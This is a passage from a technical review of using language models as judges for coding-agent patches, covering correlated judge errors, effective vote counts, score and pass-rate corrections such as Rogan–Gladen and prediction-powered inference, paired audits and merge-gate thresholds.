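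Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority served as the reference label. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, k judges are worth about

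k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. (The section on halo used the same formula for correlated criteria.) With a φ of 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike, raising φ to 0.46.

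More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of the pairs, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote. Like the hierarchical rater model, it infers each rater's table of errors from the grades alone, so it has to treat an error that most judges make as the correct answer.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets. This comparison favours people, because the reference label is the majority opinion of the same people. If most of them made the same mistake, that mistake would count as the right answer.

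The formula can also mislead teams that apply it to code, because leniency alone can make judges' errors correlate. Suppose half the patches are wrong, and every judge rejects 6% of the correct patches and accepts 50% of the wrong ones, choosing them at random. The judges share no blind spots, but their errors are concentrated on the wrong patches, so φ is 0.24 and nine such judges would count as only 3.1 votes. Calculating φ separately for correct and wrong patches avoids the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula's result is a true ratio of variances only if every judge's errors have the same variance.

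Other studies report similarly low numbers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, found that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Its panel was still more accurate than any single judge, so correlated votes can be useful. *RoPoLL* (2026) puts the limit for a pool of 13 judges at 1.4 to 2.0 votes, but it uses the correlation between the judges' scores instead of their errors. By that measure, 13 perfect judges would count as one vote. None of these studies tested code review, and Kohli notes that the overlap may differ there.

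### Wrong in the same places

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the errors of many more models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

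That measure doesn't work for pass/fail verdicts, because two judges that are both wrong about a patch must have given the same verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch used a comparison that does work in their study of rubric grading, which included Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took the 84 graded judgments on which Jev was most confidently wrong and checked whether three language models gave the same wrong answer. As a baseline, they used how often each language model gave that answer for other works with the same criterion and the same correct label, so a general tendency to grade low could not explain the result.

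The language models repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Combining the judges into a jury never significantly improved on the most accurate judge.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of the rubric. Where several people had graded the same work, they disagreed among themselves on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors.

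In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, four judges scored 517 programs that people had written with AI help. The reference labels came from the contest's own tests. The researchers split each judge's scores at that judge's median so that differences in severity would not count as disagreement. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.51. Without information about the participants' earlier work, kappa was 0.37.

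This moderate agreement does not show which judge to trust. DeepSeek was by far the best at telling accepted programs from rejected ones, with a score of 0.92 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it agreed least with the other judges on average. The OpenAI model and Gemini agreed with each other most, but scored only 0.82 and 0.77. A team without labels might therefore have dropped its best judge for disagreeing too often.

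The differences in average agreement are within the margin of error, and the median split may have produced part of the pattern. The contest accepted only 31% of the programs, so the split falls among the rejected ones and agreement depends partly on how judges rank them.

Averaging the four judges' rankings gave 0.87, which is better than the average judge (0.80) but worse than DeepSeek alone. The judges' errors were therefore not identical, and a panel is a reasonable choice for a team that doesn't know which judge is best.

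### More tasks do not remove a judge's preferences

If the judges are biased, a team might hope to average the bias away by testing its coding agents on more tasks. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows why this fails, using generalizability theory. In a comparison of agents on T tasks, with m judges and r runs, the error variance is

E = V(agent × task)/T + V(agent × judge)/m + V(agent × task × judge)/(Tm) + V(run)/(Tmr)

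The second term is the variance that arises because some judges like some agents more than other judges do. It does not contain T, so more tasks can't reduce it. With one judge and unlimited tasks, reliability approaches

V(agent) / (V(agent) + V(agent × judge))

and can go no higher.

Anand estimated this ceiling from nine judges' scores for 42 combinations of model and prompt on four sets of chatbot tasks. On MT-Bench, one judge drawn from the nine could reach a reliability of at most 0.60. The nine included an old model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the ceiling was 0.80, and the other three sets had ceilings between 0.83 and 0.93. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 on MT-Bench with 30 tasks would take 25 judges similar to the nine, or five similar to the six current models.

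How a team asks for grades can matter more than how many judges it uses. Replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80. Having judges compare each answer with a fixed opponent raised it to 0.99, although that estimate comes from only 11 systems. The comparisons also introduced a position bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

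Adding judges reduces only the effect of preferences on which they differ. Preferences they all share add to V(agent) and make the benchmark look more reliable. Suppose that true differences between agents have a variance of 0.6, shared preferences unrelated to quality add 0.4, and preferences specific to each judge add 0.25. The ceiling on reliability is then 1.0/1.25 = 0.80 for one judge and approaches 1 for a large panel. But the correlation between the panel's scores and true quality can't exceed √0.6, or about 0.77. The leniency towards skilled agents that *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found is largely shared by the judges.

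Anand found a gap between the reliability and accuracy of grades for news summaries. Using 50 articles and nine judges instead of ten articles and one judge raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but rank correlation with three experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Accuracy in identifying the experts' top three systems stayed close to chance.

### One judge under one prompt

When a study uses only one judge and one prompt, every error is shared. That is why Zhu got a KR-20 of 0.52 both for Claude Haiku's checklist verdicts and for the true verdicts. KR-20 divides the variation in the verdicts among the answers, the checklist points and a remainder. If the judge is too generous, the answers it favors look better or the checklist points it favors look easier. Its other errors go into the remainder. None of the variation is attributed to the judge, because the judge and prompt stayed the same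 throughout.

Judges with very different error rates can therefore have nearly the same KR-20. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 was 0.451 for a judge that was wrong on 10% of the points, and 0.457 for one that was wrong on 20% but graded answers that differed more in quality.

Two other statistics that need no labels have a similar problem. At four pass marks, Haiku made the right pass/fail decision for 90% to 96% of the answers. A dependability index designed for pass marks gave 0.52 to 0.74, and the Livingston–Lewis estimate of accuracy gave 0.75 to 0.88. The true verdicts, which contain no errors, got similar values (0.54 to 0.68 and 0.75 to 0.85), so these results are not evidence of a mediocre judge. Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the true verdicts as well, to see what a perfect judge would get.

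Measured against the true verdicts, the judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but overlooked only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five. Testing several prompt wordings would show how much the verdicts depend on wording, but it would not reveal leniency that persists under every wording.

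### What other evidence can expose

A more diverse panel can expose errors that only some judges make. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. At those correlations, 21 judges from one family would be equivalent to 1.8 independent votes, and 21 judges from different families would be equivalent to 2.7. Kohli found a smaller difference, 0.44 compared with 0.39, but measured only two same-family pairs. In Kohli's study, a panel of the most accurate judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to just 1.93 independent votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

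A single judge that disagrees with the others can be informative. On a set of learners' essays, people placed 36% of the criterion scores at the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models never placed more than 4.2% there. The Decider, in one of its scoring modes, was about as accurate on these essays as a human rater. But without human grades, a team would see only that the Decider disagreed with the other judges.

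Human anchors can reveal severity that all the judges share, as in the anchored calibration of the previous section. They can also reveal that the judges are too lenient towards one kind of patch, if the anchors include enough patches of that kind.

How well human ratings expose errors that the judges share depends on how much the human raters agree. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), the human raters were unanimous on 81 of 115 patches before discussing them, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. Nine of the disagreements were about changes that went beyond the issue, and only two were about whether the code was correct. Human ratings may therefore be a better check on correctness than on scope. They still can't expose an oversight that people share with the judges, such as forgetting that a password might be a number.

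Running the code can expose that oversight, even if every person and every judge approved the patch, but only if some test tries a numeric password. Tests written by a model may not try one. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which such tests mirrored the errors of the model that wrote them. Test ideas should therefore also come from other sources, such as the official fix or a person who knows how people use the program.

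Judges can also expose errors in the tests. Crupi and colleagues found that a judge had correctly rejected a few methods that passed their tests but were wrong.

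## Correcting the grades: methods, label costs and results

Corrections that use only the judges' own grades make judges consistent with each other but can't remove errors the judges share. Using reference labels can bring grades closer to the truth, though on code the gains so far are small, and one common shortcut makes the grades much worse.

### Corrections that need no labels

A facet model's severity-adjusted scores matter most when different judges grade different patches. If the lenient judge from the earlier pass/fail example graded all of one agent's patches and the strict judge graded all of another's, two equally good agents could have pass rates of 82% and 38%. If both judges also graded enough of the same patches to link their severities, the model would estimate a pass rate of 62% for both agents. When every judge grades every patch, the adjustment hardly matters for comparing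 agents, because the same severities affect each agent's average.

Rotating the judges achieves much the same without a statistical model. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) shuffle the tasks and assign them to the judges in turn. With five judges, each grades a fifth of every agent's work, so a strict judge lowers all the agents' averages about equally. This takes no more calls than using a single judge.

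To compare this with other ways of assigning judges, suppose a team can afford B judge calls for each of T tasks. Let G be the variance between an agent's attempts at the same task, S the variance of the K judges' severities, and R the remaining variance. Apart from a term for differences between tasks, which is always the same, the variance of an agent's average score is:

| Who grades | Variance | Example, times T |
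|---|---|---|
| All K judges grade each attempt | (KG + R) / (TB) | 0.56 |
| A random judge grades each attempt | (G + S + R) / (TB) | 0.54 |
| The judges take turns | (G + R) / (TB) | 0.35 |

The example uses five judges, five calls per question and the variances that Zhu and colleagues estimated for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to chatbot questions (G = 0.27, S = 0.95, R = 1.49).

With five calls per question, a single judge put a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of simulated evaluations, compared with 33% for random assignment, 27% for all five judges together and 20% for rotation. On a benchmark of mental-health conversations, a single judge disagreed with the panel about the top model 20% of the time, and the methods that used several judges never did.

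The formulas count only judge calls. With coding agents, five attempts at a task usually cost far more than five reviews, so a team would probably rotate the judges across tasks and collect one patch per task. Rotation doesn't help with a merge gate, where the decision on a borderline patch would depend on which judge happened to review it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, pull each judge towards the panel's consensus. Their judges compare pairs of answers, and each judge keeps its own Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. When a judge compares answers by models i and j, model i's rating changes by

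K(r − p)

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the chance of winning implied by the current ratings, and K sets the size of the step. UDA trains a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace r with a value between 0 and 1. The network sees numerical representations of both answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can learn to discount a win for an answer that resembles the judge's own. Its training target is the average of all the judges' ordinary ratings.

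On 100 new questions, UDA reduced the spread between ten judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. But the average of the ten judges' unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so a team that has already paid for all ten could average them instead. More agreement between judges also doesn't guarantee more accuracy. When the researchers withheld the judge's own answer from the network, the judges agreed slightly more with each other, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510.

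The method can also make good judges less accurate, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three judges' ratings of an agent have errors of −3, 0 and +6 points, and each rating moves halfway to the average. The errors become −1, +0.5 and +3.5, so the total error falls from 9 points to 5, although the accurate judge is now off by 0.5 points. If the errors are 0, +3 and +6 instead, they become +1.5, +3 and +4.5. The total error is still 9 points, and the accurate judge is now off by 1.5. On the contest programs described in the previous section, the best judge agreed least with the others, so this kind of correction might have harmed it most.

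### Putting a judge's scores on a human scale

With human scores for some of the works, a team can convert a judge's scores to the human scale. Let M be the mean and S the standard deviation of the scores on these anchors, with subscript H for people and J for the judge. A new score x from the judge then becomes:

- Mean offset: x + (M_H − M_J)
- Linear equating: M_H + (S_H / S_J)(x − M_J)
- Equipercentile equating: the human score with the same percentile rank as x

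Suppose human scores for a set of patches average 70 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the judge's scores average 55 with a standard deviation of 10. A patch that the judge scores 65 gets 80 with the offset and 90 with linear equating. If 84% of the judge's scores are 65 or lower, equipercentile equating gives the patch the score that 84% of human scores are at or below.

Sunkavalli tested these corrections on the Portuguese essays, estimating each correction from 100 anchors and applying it to 400 other essays. The table shows the typical error, averaged over the judges and 200 random splits. It also shows the pass/fail mistakes of Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges, at a pass mark of 600.

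| Correction | Typical error | Fails, but human score passes | Passes, but human score fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Ten anchors gave most of the improvement. After the offset correction, the error was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. An offset estimated from n anchors is off by roughly 159/√n points, which soon becomes small compared with how much the judges disagree with people about individual essays.

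Adding a constant to the scores cannot remove those disagreements. Nova Lite still misclassified 26% of the essays after the offset. Giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180 points, only modestly worse than the corrected judges' error. Some of the error may come from the human scores, but trained people can agree much more closely. On one set of English essays, two trained raters disagreed about whether to pass 4% of the essays, compared with a median of 66% for uncorrected judges.

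Most of the poor result for equipercentile equating would probably remain with unlimited anchors, although Sunkavalli attributes it to overfitting. For a judge with a typical correlation of 0.52 with the human scores, a least-squares line leaves an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.52²) ≈ 154 points. Any correction that also reproduces the spread of the human scores leaves about 180 × √(2 − 2 × 0.52) ≈ 176. The "linear" result therefore looks like that of a least-squares line, which has a flatter slope than the formula above and pulls scores towards the mean. The least-squares line is better for a team that wants the smallest error on each patch, while matching the human distribution is better for one that cares more about passing the right share of patches.

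### Correcting a pass rate

For pass/fail verdicts, the closest equivalent is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A judge with false acceptance rate F and Youden index J accepts a share q = F + Jp of an agent's patches, where p is the share that are correct. Solving for p gives

p = (q − F) / J

In the hypothetical upgrade from the section on skilled agents, the correction gives (0.772 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 68% for the old version, which matches the true share.

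Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for model judges and add a confidence interval. If A is the acceptance rate on correct patches, n the number of patches the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of labelled wrong and correct patches, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + p²A(1 − A)/m₁] / J²

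Dividing by J² makes the correction very imprecise for a weak judge. With few labels, the correction can also produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, one dataset had only three labelled items from outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

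Prediction-powered inference starts from the labels instead. A team labels a random sample of the current patches and calculates

p = (share correct in the sample) + λ(judge's acceptance rate on the other patches − its acceptance rate on the sample)

Suppose 66 of 100 sampled patches are correct, and the judge accepts 75% of the sample and 77.2% of the other patches. The sample seems to contain slightly worse patches than the rest, so the method raises the estimate a little above 66%. The basic version, with λ = 1, gives 68.2%. The tuned version, PPI++, uses the λ that minimises the variance, here about 0.45, and gives 67.0%. With λ = 0, the judge's grades have no effect on the estimate.

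For the judge in the example, with 100 labelled patches and 1,000 others, the methods compare as follows:

| Estimate of the share correct | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 4.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.0 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 4.9 |
| PPI++ | 4.2 |

The uncorrected acceptance rate has a standard error of only 1.3 points but is 9.2 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes this bias but performs far worse than using the labels alone, because it uses them only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate directly what share of the sample is correct. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the basic prediction-powered estimate always has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen.

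PPI++ is the only method in the table that beats using the labels alone, and its advantage is modest. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. Here ρ is 0.44, so 100 labels are worth at most about 125. A correlation of 0.8 would raise that limit to almost 280.

One advantage of Rogan–Gladen, as Lee and colleagues show, is that it stays unbiased when the share of correct patches changes after the labelling, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. A team could then label one version's patches and reuse the error rates for the next version without labelling more.

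### Why old labels make comparisons worse

That proviso fails when a judge becomes more lenient towards a better agent. The new version's acceptance rate is then F + Jp + δ, with F and J from the old version and δ the rise caused by the changed error rates. Putting this into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of p + δ/J, so the error is

e_T = δ / J

In the example, δ was 6 points and J was 0.4, so the error is 6 / 0.4 = 15 points. The judge accepts 84% of the new version's patches, which the correction converts to (0.84 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 85%, but the true share is 70%. The upgrade's true gain is 2 points. The uncorrected grades showed a gain of 6.8 points, and the corrected grades show 17.

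The same problem occurs with real upgrades. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* applied the old version's error rates to the new version in all 60 combinations of judge and version pair. The comparison's average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and 59 of the 60 comparisons got worse. In 35% of the 60, the corrected success rate fell below 0% or above 100% and had to be reset to the nearest limit.

Sampling noise, which the correction also divides by J, explains part of this increase. In simulations of judges whose errors did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the average error by 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The increase also depends on the judge. In the incomplete data from Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

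Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when the same error rates were used to correct two models' grades. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a Youden index (J) of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's. In one comparison, correcting with shared error rates led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the difference between the two values could be zero before sharing error rates.

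That check is necessary but can miss the problem. If a judge's acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90% on correct patches and from 40% to 50% on wrong ones, J remains 0.4, but δ is 10 points and the corrected rate is off by 25 points. A team should compare the two error rates separately. Both checks need labels for the new version, which removes most of the saving.

### Auditing both versions on the same tasks

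Li recommends a paired audit instead. The team picks tasks at random, labels both versions' patches for each one, and applies PPI++ to the differences:

D = (true difference on the audited tasks) + λ(judged difference on all tasks − judged difference on the audited tasks)

Suppose that on 80 audited tasks the new version solves 12 that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one solved, a gain of 5 points. If the judge's grades show a gain of 10 points on those tasks but 7 on all 250, and λ is 0.2, the estimate is 5 + 0.2 × (7 − 10) = 4.4 points. Choosing the audited tasks at random keeps the estimate unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge favours one version.

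In simulated audits of 80 tasks, intervals from the labels alone were 14.9 points wide on average. PPI++ narrowed them by about 5%, to 14.2 points, and the basic method with λ = 1 widened them to 19.8. Intervals from the judges' grades alone included the true difference in only 80% of the combinations, instead of the intended 95%.

The judges add so little because two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only tasks where the outcomes differ show which version is better, and on those tasks the judge has to be right about both patches. The median correlation between the judged and true differences was 0.21, compared with 0.31 between verdicts and test results for a single version. Averaging three judges' verdicts helped a little, raising the ideal value of each label from 1.08 to 1.15 labels.

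An 80-task audit is still too small for most upgrades. Suppose two versions differ in outcome on 25% of tasks, and one is better by 5 points. Detecting that 5-point difference four times out of five, for future tasks of the same kind, takes about 780 labelled pairs without a judge and about 740 with a judge whose correlation is 0.21. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. Li suggests a rough minimum of 40 tasks because intervals become too narrow in very small audits, but 40 tasks are enough to establish only a large difference. If good tests already exist for every task, running them all is simpler than auditing a sample, and the judge adds nothing to the comparison.

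### What a merge gate gains

A merge gate accepts or rejects individual patches, so a correct average is of limited use. In the earlier example of 1,000 patches, 167 of them wrong, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort passes 785 correct patches and 76 wrong ones.

If the judge returns only pass or fail, adjusting for its severity can't change which patches get merged. All 861 passed patches have the same grade, so any correction shifts them equally and can't identify the 76 wrong ones. With more judges, the team can choose how many passes to require. But a Rasch model gives the same estimated quality to all patches with the same number of passes from the same judges, so knowing the judges' severities doesn't separate them further. The team could make the judge stricter by rewording the prompt, but would then have to measure the error rates again.

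If the judge gives a score or a probability, the team can move the threshold. In this example, suppose a higher threshold makes the judge one logit stricter on both correct and wrong patches:

| | Correct patches merged | Wrong patches merged | Wrong among merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 785 | 76 | 8.8% |
| One logit stricter | 715 | 39 | 5.2% |

The stricter gate stops 37 more wrong patches but also rejects 70 more correct ones. That is worthwhile if merging a wrong patch does at least 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The team can move the threshold back if a new version of the judge is stricter.

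To set the threshold, the team would have to label about 420 patches. That should yield roughly 70 wrong ones, the number needed to measure a false acceptance rate of about 23% with a standard error of 5 points. The team should also check that the probabilities contain more information than the verdicts. Li's judges gave a probability with every verdict, but one judge's probabilities were not consistently more useful than its verdicts for comparing versions.

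A stricter threshold doesn't help when the judge misses a fault entirely. If the judge doesn't check how the faulty PostgreSQL patch handles a numeric password, it may rate the patch as almost certainly correct, and the patch will pass at either threshold. A test that tries a numeric password will catch the fault. If an engineer spends 20 minutes on each extra rejection, at $100 an hour, the stricter threshold's 107 extra rejections cost about $3,570, or $96 for each wrong patch stopped.

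The team could instead keep the current threshold and have a model write extra tests for the 861 accepted patches. If these tests catch half of the 76 wrong patches and fail 3% of the correct ones, the engineer has 62 failures to check, which costs $54 per wrong patch stopped. The tests are then the better value if writing and running them costs less than about $1.85 per patch.

The result depends heavily on how many correct patches the tests reject. The most sensitive model-written tests in the section on severity caught 89% of wrong patches but failed half of the correct ones. At those rates, the engineer would have to check about 460 failures, each wrong patch stopped would cost more than $225, and the stricter threshold would be cheaper. Money is therefore better spent on more tests for correctness, when someone can keep them faithful to the issue, and on human scores for readability,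 which tests can't settle.

The confirmed failures also provide reference labels, but they are not a random sample of patches, so the team can't use them directly in a prediction-powered estimate.

### Remedies for each bias

Some remedies change how the judge works instead of correcting its grades afterwards. For example, grading each criterion in a separate call can reduce halo. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on several dimensions instead of making one overall choice. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, though few of their questions involved code.

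| Bias | How to detect it | Remedy | Labels needed | Evidence on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Compare judges on shared patches, or measure both error rates | Facet adjustment or rotation; offset for scores; new threshold for a gate | None relative to the panel; 10 to 30 human scores for an offset; about 420 labelled patches for the example gate | Large differences between judges; the offset results come from essays |
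| Halo | Change one quality of the code and see whether other scores move | Separate call for each criterion | None if tests confirm what each edit changed | Little, and inconclusive |
| Central tendency | Compare the spread of scores on the same patches | Centrality parameter, or equating to human scores | None relative to the panel; about 100 human scores for equating | Varies widely between judges |
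| Position and misleading notes | Show each pair in both orders, with and without notes | Average the two orders; keep notes out of the prompt | None | Clear effects, mostly in small models |
| Self-preference | Cross at least three judges with three authors | New conversation; judge from another model family | About 100 wrong patches per author to detect a bias of 22 points | A new conversation helped GPT-5; other results are mixed |
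| Change of judge version | Grade the same anchors with both versions | Estimate severity again | None to detect a change; about 70 borderline patches for a shift of one logit | The measured shifts come from essays |
| Leniency towards skilled agents | Compare error rates on each agent's own patches | Paired audit of both versions | At least 40 tasks; about 740 to detect a gain of 5 points | Strong, from 43 agent configurations on the same issues |
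| Errors that all judges share | Check verdicts against tests or experts | Better tests; labels for current patches | Some for every new kind of patch | A few Django patches, and leniency shared across companies' judges |
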